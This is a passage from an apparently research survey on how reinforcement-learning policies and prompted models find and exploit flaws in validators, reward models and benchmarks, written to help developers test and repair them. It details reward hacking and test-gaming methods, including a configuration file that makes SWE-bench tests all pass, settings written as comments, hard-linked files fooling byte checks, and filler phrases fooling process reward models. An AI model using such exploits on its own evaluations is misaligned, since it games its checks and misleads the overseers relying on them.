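*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest comparison of searchers. It introduces SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems in which a language model writes a plan to score as many points as it can. Thirty-two, the Historical set, come from real regulations such as airline ticket terms and drug patent law. The researchers removed amendments that regulators had later made to close loopholes, and used those amendments as an answer key. Another 20, the Synthetic set, contain planted loopholes, and the Fictional set retells those 20 in invented worlds.

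The searcher receives the rules and the scoring rubric. A second language model, acting as a simulator, translates each plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their effects and calculates the score. A plan that breaks a rule earns nothing, and a valid plan earns more if it beats the best score so far. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the system writes a new rule, called a patch, to close it.

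Each searcher could write 60 plans per rule system, starting from the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

- Best-of-n sampling drew all 60 from the unchanged model, without any patches.
- Iterated prompting also left the model unchanged but added the growing list of patches to its prompt.
- Evolutionary prompting kept a population of plans and had the model combine and alter the high-scoring ones.
- Reinforcement learning (RL) wrote six plans in each of ten rounds and updated the model's weights after every round, using a variant of GRPO. It saw the patches too.

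Recall is the share of loopholes in the answer key that at least one plan exploited. Precision is the share of plans that matched some loophole in the key.

| Searcher | Recall, Historical | Recall, Synthetic | Recall, Fictional | Precision, Historical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% | 84.34% |
| Iterated prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% | 79.32% |
| Evolutionary prompting | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% | 78.73% |
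| RL | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% | 90.85% |

On the Historical set, RL beat best-of-n by 7.5 points, but the optimiser was not the only difference, since the model never saw the patches under best-of-n. RL beat iterated prompting by about 18 points. This comparison is fairer because iterated prompting also showed the model patches, but without updating its weights. Patches alone do not seem to have helped the unchanged model, which found more loopholes in a single batch without them.

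The ranking changes on the planted loopholes. Best-of-n led on the Fictional set, 8.5 points ahead of RL, and evolutionary prompting narrowly led on the Synthetic set. Liu and colleagues explain that each planted system concentrates its weakness around one loophole, so searchers soon find most of what is there. That would explain a smaller lead for RL, but not why other methods overtook it. Perhaps 60 independent draws work well for finding a single loophole, while RL uses part of its budget on variations of plans that have already scored well. A developer who chose a searcher by its results on planted loopholes would not have chosen the one that did best on real regulations.

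The recall figures need some caution because a language model decided whether a plan matched an amendment, though it agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. More seriously, high recall does not necessarily mean a varied search, because one broad plan can match many amendments. One RL plan for buying airline tickets combined so many tricks that it matched nine of the ten amendments in the key. Liu and colleagues also report no repeats with other seeds, so a gap as small as the one between evolutionary prompting and RL on the Synthetic set could easily be chance.

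Liu and colleagues also had another language model rate the plans' feasibility on a four-point scale. RL's Historical plans averaged 2.8, and those from evolutionary prompting averaged 1.9. After they removed near-duplicates, 12.8 percent of RL's plans matched nothing in the key, slightly more than for iterated or evolutionary prompting. They treat this as a measure of novelty, but an unmatched plan may also be one that exploits no loophole.

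The study does not report how much the loopholes found by different searchers overlap, so it does not measure the value of combining searchers. This is its main gap for a developer who wants to use several. Together, RL and best-of-n might have found anywhere from 61.25 percent of the Historical loopholes, if RL found every one that best-of-n did, to all of them.

### Different optimisers, one flaw

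Other researchers have held one reward flaw constant and measured how far each optimiser leads a policy to exploit it. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models that take images and text. Their most extreme reward gave +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for everything else, whatever the image contained. They compared GRPO with two related algorithms, RLOO and DAPO. RLOO compares each response's reward with the mean reward of the others in its group, but does not divide the difference by the spread of the rewards. DAPO is a version of GRPO with separate limits on how far an update can raise or lower the probability of a token (a word or part of one).

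With GRPO, 48 to 53 percent of outputs were exploits, depending on the model's size, compared with 67 to 68 percent with RLOO. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2 percent in a model with 2 billion parameters to 45.5 percent in one with 8 billion, so it was close to RLOO's rate in the smaller model and to GRPO's in the larger one.

Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO resists because it reduces the effect of extreme rewards, though they did not test this explanation separately. If one response in a group of eight contains the phrase, RLOO gives it an advantage of 6, while GRPO gives it about 2.5 and would do so even if the reward were +500. Every policy was trained with the same rewarded phrase, so the results show how thoroughly each optimiser exploits a flaw, but not whether different optimisers find different flaws.

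Evolution strategies might differ more because they explore by changing a model's weights, whereas GRPO varies the tokens that one policy samples. The method in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly adds noise to all of a language model's weights to make 30 altered copies, scores them, and moves the original towards the better ones. The researchers rewarded a model for answers close in length to the shortest correct answer, without checking correctness. When asked for a primary colour, the model could get the same reward for three random symbols as for "Red".

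Some GRPO runs learned to answer in nonsense symbols, while the evolution strategy reached a similar reward without doing so. Qiu and colleagues propose that sampling token by token gives a policy more chances to find an exploit. They also suggest that an evolution strategy favours weights when nearby weights also score well, which may rule out fragile exploits. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for the broader theory behind this, and the Q*bert bug shows that evolution strategies can find exploits too. They ran each setting four times but do not say how many GRPO runs exploited the reward. Their averages and standard deviations exclude those runs, so the reported spread does not reflect whether a run exploited the reward, which is the difference that would matter most to someone testing a validator.

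### Temperature, entropy and the penalty for leaving the starting model

Temperature controls how often a model picks an unlikely token. At temperature T, each token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the model's score for that token. Suppose a token is one hundredth as likely as the top-scoring token when T is 1. It is about one twentieth as likely when T is 1.5, and less than one four-millionth as likely when T is 0.3. A low temperature can therefore make an exploit that begins with an unlikely word too rare to find in practice. Raising the temperature produces more exploits, but also more nonsense. Some samplers also discard all but the most likely tokens, which makes certain texts impossible under any seed.

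Liu and colleagues varied such settings on three of the Historical systems, as possible defences against exploitation. At the normal temperature of 1, RL had an average recall of 0.70. Lowering the temperature to 0.3 reduced this to 0.57, the largest drop from any defence they tried, and raising it to 1.5 increased it to 0.80. A developer testing a validator wants the policy to find loopholes, and so would choose the higher temperature. But the recalls on individual systems are all multiples of 0.1, which suggests ten known loopholes per system. If so, the drop to 0.57 is from 21 of 30 loopholes to 17, and without repeated runs it could be partly chance.

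An entropy bonus rewards a policy for keeping its choices spread out, so the policy should take longer to settle on one behaviour. In the same three systems, recall with a bonus ranged from 0.63 to 0.73 and showed no clear trend.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how common an exploit can become. In theory, a policy that fully optimises reward minus a penalty of strength β multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If an exploit starts at one response in 10,000 and has a reward of 1 while everything else has a reward of 0, it ends up in about 69 percent of responses when β is 0.1. When β is 0.5, it stays below one in 1,000 however long training lasts.

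The experiments only partly agree with this. Qiu and colleagues saw nonsense symbols when β was 0 or 0.01 but not when it was 0.0167 or higher. On SocioHack, recall stayed between 0.67 and 0.73 as β was raised from 0 to 0.5. Perhaps ten updates move the policy so little that the penalty has almost no effect. Resetting the trained weights every three rounds also made little difference, with recall at 0.67. If the policy hardly moves, the weight updates are less likely to explain RL's 18-point lead over iterated prompting. Repeating the experiments with other seeds would help to test this.

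### Longer runs

Longer training gives low-exposure exploits time to collect the rewards they need. It can also replace one exploit with another. In another experiment, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns at a time, one more common and the other accepted more often by the judge. In three of the six runs, the common pattern took hold first, but the other followed 10, 20 or 130 steps later and had displaced it by step 300. Once the first exploit fills most of a GRPO group, only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can score above the group's average. A developer who inspected the policy at only one point in training could therefore have missed one of the two exploits.

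A policy that does not exploit the reward in a short training run may simply not have learned anything yet. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* reports pilot runs of between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study. The policies did not exploit the reward, but the paper notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to do so. The absence of exploitation is stronger evidence for a validator when the policy has clearly improved at the task.

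Liu and colleagues extended RL from 10 rounds to 100 on five Historical systems. The best scores came early in most of them, but new loopholes kept accumulating to the end. The totals ranged from 12 for the basketball salary cap to 65 for airline tickets. These runs do not isolate the effect of the number of rounds, because the growing list of patches kept changing what could earn reward.

Many of the patches blocked the wording of a plan but not its mechanism. In the drug patent and credit card systems, later plans kept the structure of earlier exploits, with the wording changed to comply with the patches. Some of the "new" loopholes are therefore probably old ones in different words, so the totals probably overstate how many loopholes were added by training for longer.

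Blocking a pattern completely can also just lead training to another one. When Lyu and colleagues made a judge reject the winning pattern and repeated the run, a different pattern took hold. It did so only 10 steps later than the original had in one case, and 20 steps later in another.

### The starting model

Of all these settings, the starting model can change an exploit's exposure the most, far more than the seed can. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the original model produced any of the 14 patterns only about once in 9,000 responses. After fine-tuning on examples in which 4 percent contained a single pattern, the model used that pattern in about 4 percent of its responses.

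The starting model can also change which optimiser exposes a flaw. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) compared GRPO with an older policy-gradient algorithm, A2C, on several models trained against learned reward models. Exploitation appeared as a rising validator reward while the policy's win rate in comparisons fell or stayed flat. Gemma2-2B exploited the reward clearly under A2C but only mildly, late in training, under GRPO. Llama3.1-8B showed the reverse, with sustained exploitation under GRPO and none clearly visible under A2C. Qwen3-4B-Base showed no sustained exploitation under either algorithm, so testing that model alone would not have exposed a flaw.

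The models differed less on SocioHack. Liu and colleagues repeated RL on the Historical set with four other open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. These models found 46 to 52 percent of the loopholes, compared with 61 percent for the main model. Models with similar recall may still have found different loopholes.

Earlier training matters too, not only the model family. Policies trained first on the Historical systems reached recall more than 15 points higher on both planted sets than policies trained directly on those sets. That figure is for the best of several saved policies, so it is somewhat inflated. Even so, it suggests that RL's weak results on the planted sets were due in good part to where the search started.

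A developer can sometimes get a different starting point by changing the prompt instead of the model. In EleutherAI's tests, Qwen 3 32B exploited far more of the unfamiliar flaws when the prompt asked it to look for them.

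## Policies trained to differ and policies trained to attack

Changing the seed, optimiser or starting model makes policies differ only by chance. The validator is still their only source of reward, so once a policy has settled on an easy exploit, nothing pushes it towards a harder one. A developer can instead reward policies for behaving differently from one another, or for earning validator reward that their behaviour does not merit.

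### Keeping one policy for each kind of behaviour

Quality-diversity search looks for high-scoring solutions that differ from one another. Its best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. It sorts candidates into cells by what they do and compares scores only within a cell.

SETA task 1219, in which the agent must set up a virtual display, can serve as a hypothetical example.

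1. The developer chooses descriptors, which are measurements of behaviour. Here they could be three yes-or-no questions about the final state of the machine. Does the package manager list software that has no working contents? Is a dummy process posing as the display server? Does the query program differ from the official copy? The answers define eight cells.
2. Several starting policies attempt the task. The test suite scores each attempt, the answers put it in a cell, and each cell keeps only its best-scoring policy.
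3. The algorithm picks an occupied cell at random, copies its policy and alters the copy. For a language-model agent, this could mean adding noise to the weights, training briefly or changing the prompt.
4. The altered policy attempts the task. It takes over the cell that matches its behaviour if that cell is empty or if it beats the policy already there. The algorithm then returns to step 3.

A full pass in SETA earns 1.2. Suppose one policy has replaced the query program and earns a full pass, while another has installed hollow packages but still fails half the tests and earns 0.5. An ordinary evolutionary search would soon drop the weaker policy. In MAP-Elites the two never compete, so the hollow-package policy survives, and a later alteration may turn it into a full pass. If the search went well, the archive would hold one entry for each of the three known routes to a pass, along with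 some combinations. An honest solution would sit in the cell where every answer is no. Because agents behave slightly differently on each run, a policy that scored well by luck can keep its cell for a long time, so the developer should occasionally rescore the stored policies.

A novelty bonus is a simpler way to encourage variety. The policy earns V(y) + w × d(y), where d(y) is the average distance between the descriptors of its latest behaviour and those of the most similar earlier ones. The developer has to set the weight w, which MAP-Elites does not need. If w is too small, the policy stays with the first exploit it finds, and if w is too large, it does strange things that earn no validator reward. A single policy with a novelty bonus also moves on from each exploit, so the developer has to save copies of it during training.

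Population-based training also produces many policies, but it tends to make them more alike. It trains them in parallel with different hyperparameters, and at intervals the worst policies copy the weights and settings of the best, with small changes. Suppose the worst four of 20 policies each copy one of the best four in every round. If one policy finds an exploit that outscores everything else, its descendants will fill the population in about six rounds, leaving the developer with 20 policies that share the same exploit. The method is good at tuning hyperparameters, so it may find an exploit that a badly tuned run would miss. To keep the variety, the developer has to save each policy before another overwrites it.

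### When the descriptors miss what matters

The three questions about task 1219 work because whoever wrote them already knew the exploits. A developer who didn't know them might sort attempts by running time and number of commands. The archive could then fill with fast, slow, long and short versions of the fake query program.

The archive can also miss an unforeseen exploit. If a policy tampers with the test runner, the answer to all three questions is no, which puts it in the same cell as the honest solutions. Both earn 1.2, so whichever came first keeps the cell. The developer may find an honest solution there and never learn of the exploit. Saving every attempt that earns full reward, not just those in the archive, is an easy precaution.

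Descriptors can be drawn from past incidents. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the causes of known exploits in agent benchmarks into eight classes. These include answers that the agent can read, judges that follow instructions hidden in the text they are grading, and validators that rely on output the agent can influence. An archive with a cell for each class would push a search towards different kinds of exploit, but the classes may be too broad. All three exploits in task 1219 seem to belong to the last class listed here, because each one corrupts a report that the test suite relies on, so the archive would keep only one of them.

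Descriptors can also come from the agent itself. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) uses a genetic algorithm to look for varied episodes in which a fixed policy breaks a safety requirement. It groups states by the agent's estimates Q(s, a) of the reward it will collect after taking action a in state s. Two states count as the same if Q(s, a)/d, rounded up, is equal for every action, so a larger d merges more states. On two standard control problems, the search found significantly more faults than random testing did with the same number of episodes.

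That method tests a policy, and a developer would need to take care when using it on a validator. If an agent expects the same reward from a real display and a faked one, the method would group the two together and hide the difference the developer is looking for.

### Paying for undeserved reward

An attacker is a searcher that gets credit for fooling the validator. A natural objective for it is

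V(y) − λ T̂(y),

where V is the validator reward, T̂ is an estimate of the true reward and λ sets how much the estimate counts. If λ is 1 and the estimate is exact, the objective equals the amount by which the validator overpays. But a developer who had an exact T̂ would simply use it as the validator.

Errors in the estimate therefore matter a great deal. If T̂ = T + e, where e is the error, then with λ = 1 the objective becomes (V − T) − e, so the attacker gains as much when the estimate is too low as when the validator's score is too high. For example, a wrong answer in a confident tone might get V = 1 and T̂ = 0.9, because the tone inflates both scores, for an attack score of 0.1. A correct answer in an odd format might get V = 1 and T̂ = 0.2, for an attack score of 0.8. The attacker will learn to write oddly formatted correct answers, and the developer will record a false alarm and miss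 the real exploit. Stronger optimisation does not help, because it also searches harder for the estimator's mistakes.

The developer needs an estimator that makes different mistakes from the validator. Hidden tests, human ratings or a differently trained model could all work, though their costs differ.

### Adv-RM: a second reward model as the estimate

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adv-RM, an attacker for learned reward models. Let R₁ be the target reward model's score for the attacking policy's response, and R₂ another reward model's score for the same response. The policy earns R₁ − λR₂ when R₁ is above a threshold, and a lower amount otherwise. The threshold is the target's average score for an ordinary model's responses to the same prompt.

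The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. With both models on the same scale, an attacker that has passed the threshold gains about ten times as much by lowering R₂ as by raising R₁ by the same amount. It therefore favours responses that the second model scores very low but the target still scores above average. In a test with simulated preferences, 93 percent of attacks using this design succeeded, compared with 16 percent when the two models had equal weight and none without the threshold.

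In that test, a reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the true reward. The target and the estimate were smaller reward models that differed only in their seeds. An attack succeeded if the target rated the response above average while the large model rated it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. On test prompts, Adv-RM succeeded every time. Bukharin and colleagues also trained an ordinary policy on the target for three times the training time that gave the best results. Its responses met the same standard only 1.3 percent of the time, and most were decent answers with quirks such as heavy formatting.

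The team then attacked three leading reward models and asked people to judge 50 samples from each method, without telling them which method had produced which response.

| Target | Adv-RM success, human judges | Adv-RM success, Llama 405B as judge | Ordinary over-training, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 82% | 18% |

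The middle row shows how much a result can depend on the judge used in place of the true reward. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may have fooled the model judge too.

Each target had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron favoured long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B favoured text without punctuation. Attacks transferred between models weakly or not at all, so exploits collected from one reward model are a poor test of another.

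An attacker trained on a single objective can settle on one exploit, just as an ordinary policy can. The researchers added about 1,000 attacks to the reward model's training data as examples of bad responses. Adding more made the results worse, and they suspect this was because the attacks were "not very diverse". A developer could combine the attack objective with an archive to seek more varied attacks.

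Ordinary training hardly ever reached these exploits. The best evidence that they still matter is that ordinary policies trained with the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps before quality fell. This suggests some overlap between the attacker's exploits and those that longer training would reach. The overlap may be smaller than it seems, though, because a baseline that just added unrelated responses as extra training examples also did well, if less consistently.

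After two rounds of attack and retraining, Adv-RM no longer found successful attacks. The process used 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for standard training. Bukharin and colleagues concede that the method can miss any exploit that both reward models overrate. Two models trained on the same data may well have the same worst errors.

### Adversarial Reward Auditing: an estimate that learns

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, replaced the second reward model with a detector that trains alongside the attacker. The attacking policy, called the Hacker, tries to score well on a frozen reward model. The detector, called the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that a response is genuinely good. The Hacker earns

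R(y) + λ log A(y),

minus a penalty for moving away from its starting model. A response that the Auditor considers 90 percent likely to be genuine costs the Hacker about 0.1λ, while one at 1 percent costs it 4.6λ.

The Hacker gains reward when the Auditor rates its response as good, whereas an Adv-RM attacker loses reward when the second model does so. This trains the Hacker towards exploits that look like good work. Against a perfect Auditor, it would earn the most reward by doing good work, so a high-scoring Hacker response is not necessarily an exploit.

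Beigi and colleagues pick out likely exploits by comparing each Hacker response with a pair of responses that people have already ranked. They calculate a suspicion score S = (1 − C) × G. G measures how far the Hacker's reward exceeds that of the preferred response. C measures whether the Hacker's response differs from the rejected one in the same direction in activation space as the preferred response does. S is high when the Hacker's response earns more reward than the preferred one but differs from the rejected one in another direction. The Auditor trains on these suspicious responses and keeps a store of ones it has missed, so that the Hacker cannot gain reward by returning to an old exploit.

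The trained Auditor reduces the reward for suspicious responses while a new policy trains. The study covered sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), excessive length and code that games its tests. With Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training raised the rate of test gaming from 3.8 to 56.9 percent. Training with the Auditor limited it to 18.4 percent, compared with 36.4 percent when training with a reward model repaired with Adv-RM.

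Much of that difference comes from the defence, because the Auditor keeps filtering rewards during training. A fairer comparison of the two attackers uses the Hacker's responses only to retrain the reward model. The gaming rate was then 32.3 percent, and both gaming and sycophancy were about four points lower than with Adv-RM. Beigi and colleagues say that ensemble disagreement fails on these exploits because the reward models share biases from their training data, which fits the weakness that Bukharin and colleagues acknowledged. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the cause remains uncertain.

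Training on one task also changed how the Hacker behaved on others. Learning to game code tests raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, although it had earned no reward for sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised its rate of code gaming from 4.2 to 28.3 percent. So an attacker trained on a different task could be a useful extra starting point for a search.

The Auditor's performance carried over less reliably. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random genuine response above a random exploit, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Auditors transferred between sycophancy and length with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, but transfer between either of these and code gaming gave only 0.55 to 0.62. An Auditor moved to a new kind of task could therefore give an estimate of true reward that was hardly better than chance. The method also requires access to a reward model's activations,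 so it can't be used on a test suite, which has none.

### More access does not always make a better attacker

In *Reward Under Attack*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) attacked process reward models, which score every step of a solution instead of only the final answer. One attacker had full access to the reward model. It used the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the score, to find a string of up to 100 tokens that raised the scores of flawed solutions. Another attacker was a small language model that trained with GRPO on competition mathematics problems and had access only to the rewards.

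The token attack raised Skywork-1.5B's average score for flawed solutions from 0.31 to 0.92 on problems not used in the search. It barely changed the scores from the larger Skywork-7B and failed on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, where scores on new problems fell slightly. From this attack alone, a developer could have concluded that the Qwen model was robust, even though the attack used only eight solutions for the search and eight for the test.

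Within 100 training steps, GRPO raised the average reward from the Qwen model to 1.0 while accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The Qwen model scores a solution by its worst step, and adding text to a flawed solution leaves the flawed step in place, which probably explains why the token attack failed. The policy trained with GRPO could avoid flawed steps by writing no mathematics at all. GRPO had less access than the token attack, but it succeeded because it could change more of the response.

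With Skywork-1.5B as the validator, GRPO reached a reward above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 percent. Low accuracy alone is weak evidence that the policy exploited the validator, since a model of this size would solve few such problems anyway. Tiwari and colleagues therefore had the policy's solutions reworded without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score on new problems from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, so about 43 percent of the gain came from style. The rest survived rewording, but it may not reflect better reasoning, because an exploit in the content would also survive.

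### Adversarial policies in Go

The term "adversarial policy" comes from *Adversarial Policies* (2019), by Adam Gleave and co-authors, who studied simulated two-player contests such as a penalty shootout between humanoid robots. The victims had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps against earlier versions of their opponents. The attack keeps the victim fixed and trains a new policy solely to beat it, much as a relearner trains against a frozen reward.

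The best-known targets are versions of KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker that draws KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captures the ring. The attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo used almost no look-ahead, and 973 of 1,000 when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

KataGo's developer then added such positions to its training. The original attacker won only 118 of 2,000 games against an updated version with little look-ahead, and none of 400 when that version searched further. But after the researchers trained the attacker a little more, it beat the updated networks with the same kind of trap, built at the side of the board instead of in the corner.

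Further training on attack positions did not remove the weakness either. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that another retrained attacker, which used a larger, oblong ring, won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version, even when that version searched 65,536 positions per move. The original attack had won more often against undefended versions, so the defence probably made attacks harder to find.

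A fair test of a repaired validator likewise requires an attacker trained against the repaired version, not just a rerun of the old attacker. Adv-RM's failure after two rounds is stronger evidence than a rerun would be, because each round trained a new attack. But all the attacks used the same method and the same kind of estimate.

The comparison is limited because the rules of Go decide who won, so an attacker can train on the true outcome and needs no T̂. Someone attacking a validator has to estimate the true outcome, so the attacker may waste effort on the estimator's mistakes, and the developer may not recognise a successful attack. Repairs also differ. KataGo's weakness lies somewhere in a large network, and retraining shifted it without eliminating it. The same research team had found another trick, based on passing, which they could patch by hand. A fault in a test suite may be more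 like the passing trick, because a programmer can sometimes remove it exactly. Faults in learned reward models and language-model judges are probably more like the weakness in KataGo's network.

### Telling a capable model to cheat

A strong language model may need no training to attack a validator. Zeng and colleagues audited 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks of terminal work. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each task's instructions and a prompt telling them to look for shortcuts that would pass the validator. The models could not see the validator's source code.

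The attackers passed the validator in 4,848 recorded attempts. A language-model judge, with some human checking, classed 3,632 of them as exploits. In the remaining quarter, the attackers solved the task legitimately despite instructions to cheat. The exploits covered 409 tasks, or 22 percent of the total. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark that developers widely use to test leading models, 47 of 89 tasks were exploitable.

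Many of the exploits relied on small gaps between an instruction and its test. An agent asked to change a service's start-up dependencies wrote the required setting as a comment, which has no effect but passed because the validator searched for the text. Another agent, asked to repair a script that clones a disk image, made the script create a hard link, which is a second name for the same file. The validator compared the two files byte by byte and found them identical, but did not check that they were separate copies. An agent writing a disk-health monitor ignored the diagnostic data and based its reports on file names such as "healthy_ssd".

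The 409 exploitable tasks should count as a minimum. Attackers exploit many more tasks when they can read the validator's source code. Zeng and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, before any repairs. GPT-5.6-Sol exploited 69 percent of the tasks without the source code and 98 percent with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited 37 percent without it and 95 percent with it.

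A developer looking for flaws to repair should therefore show attackers the source, but hiding it would reveal more about what an ordinary agent might find by accident. Neither result measures how often a policy would find the exploits in training without a prompt telling it to cheat. That frequency depends on the exploits' exposure, as Lyu and colleagues define the term.

A team at the University of California, Berkeley, used an automated attacker to target whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the attacker scored 100 percent on five benchmarks and roughly 100 percent on a sixth without solving any tasks. It also scored about 98 percent on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73 percent on OSWorld, which tests the use of desktop software.

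In a later paper, Wang and colleagues from the same team describe BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. The coding agent first maps where the scoring code handles anything the tested agent controls. It then searches those places for the eight classes of flaw, writes an exploit, and repeatedly revises it to pass as many tasks as possible. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation. Across ten benchmarks, BenchJack recorded 219 flaws and produced a working exploit for every benchmark, with near-perfect scores on nine.

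The researchers built by hand a single exploit that defeats almost every task in SWE-bench. The benchmark runs its tests in the same container as the agent's code. Before testing, it restores known test files but leaves new files in place. An agent can therefore add a nine-line configuration file that the testing program loads automatically and that changes every result to a pass. By contrast, most of the exploits in task 1219 depend on that task's own software.

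BenchJack's results are also a limited measure of how varied exploits can be. Once an exploit passes nearly every task, the system gains little by building a different one, so the ten exploits it built don't show how many exist. The count of 219 flaws may overstate how many are exploitable, because some, such as unnecessary internet access, may be harmless on their own.

These flaws also matter outside deliberate attacks. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4 percent on SWE-bench. It got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by reading the project's history and copying the official fixes.

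## Recognising an exploit and counting distinct ones

Some of the high-scoring attempts from a search with many different policies are honest, even when the prompt tells the agents to cheat, as in the audit by Zeng and colleagues. Varied policies also find valid solutions that the designer never thought of, and these can look as strange as exploits.

In one audited task, the agent had to fix a script so that it ran under dash, a minimal command interpreter, rather than the more common bash. The agent left the bash-specific code in place and added a check that restarts the script under bash. Zeng and colleagues list this as a failure of the validator, but a designer who only needed the script to work on a machine with bash might accept the fix. The validator reward is the same whether or not the designer would accept it, so the developer needs a second label that is closer to the true reward.

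### Stricter validators and hidden tests

The easiest way to get a second label is to run another program, such as the stricter checker that Ray used, but a stricter validator also rejects more honest work. Zeng and colleagues had a language model repair the validators of 102 terminal tasks, and normally accepted a repair only after checking that honest solutions still passed. Claude Opus 5, asked simply to do the tasks, passed in 91.2 percent of attempts when the repairs were checked this way and in 71.2 percent when they were not. A developer who treated every rejection by the unchecked validators as an exploit could therefore have mislabelled about a fifth of the honest attempts. The extra strictness also did little to stop attackers who could read the validator, who still succeeded 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 63.1 percent when the repairs were checked.

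Checking a stricter validator only against old solutions can miss new honest solutions that it wrongly rejects. In one task, the repaired validator accepted all 11 recorded honest solutions but rejected a new one because that solution needed a file the repaired system no longer passed to the validator.

Hidden tests are extra tests that the policy never trains on and cannot read. They are good at catching programs that work only on the visible tests. But somebody has to write them, and they stop being hidden once a policy trains against them. A genuine attempt with a bug also fails them, so a failure does not prove an exploit. A copied answer passes every test, so hidden tests would not have caught IQuest-Coder-V1 copying official fixes. Hidden tests also need to run in a separate environment, because an agent that can tamper with the test runner can change their results too.

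### Judges and panels of judges

A language-model judge can read the full record of an attempt, so it can detect copying that no test would reveal. In the audit, a judge flagged 75 percent of the 4,848 passing attempts as exploits. The researchers then checked by hand the first 49 environments with at least one flagged attempt and found no false alarms. If those 49 were typical, the share of flagged environments that are false alarms is probably below 6 percent, by the same calculation as for clean training runs. They report no similar review of the 1,216 attempts that the judge classified as legitimate, so the number of exploits it missed is unknown.

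*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of judges to track exploitation during training. A rubric lists weighted criteria for answering a particular question. A language model decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as a weak validator in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one in others. The panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses with the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect training.

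Every 25 training steps, the researchers picked out the criteria that the validator now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three judges reject) / (weight of all new credits).

If the new credits are worth 10 points and the panel unanimously rejects 4 of them, the rate is 40 percent.

| Validator | Subject | Wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
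|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The third column is the share of all verdicts in which the validator credited a criterion and most of the panel did not. With the weak validator, training reward kept rising while the panel's reward levelled off. The medical exploitation rate rose by a similar amount, about 25 points, for larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

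The rate can vary by chance, because responses differ between checks and a criterion can lose credit at one and regain it at the next without the policy having learned anything. The rate can also rise because genuine improvements have become rarer. However, the policy trained on the weak validator also declined on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. It peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained on the strong validator kept nearly all of its gain. The researchers ran each setting with only one seed.

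Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because all three judges must reject a credit before it counts. That holds only if the panel seldom rejects good work. They compared the graders with medical and science experts using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to accuracy on passes and on fails. The three judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong validator about 80, and the weak one 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The panel agreed with experts no better than the strong validator did. The rise under the weak validator is convincing, but some of the 15 to 28 percent rate under the strong one may come from the panel's mistakes.

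A panel also takes a lot of compute, since three frontier models must grade every response at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a signal that takes less because it needs only the policy. They have the policy answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is removed. In all four main runs, this drop was at its smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. The signal can suggest when to stop a run, but it cannot label individual responses as exploits.

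### Human review and stress tests

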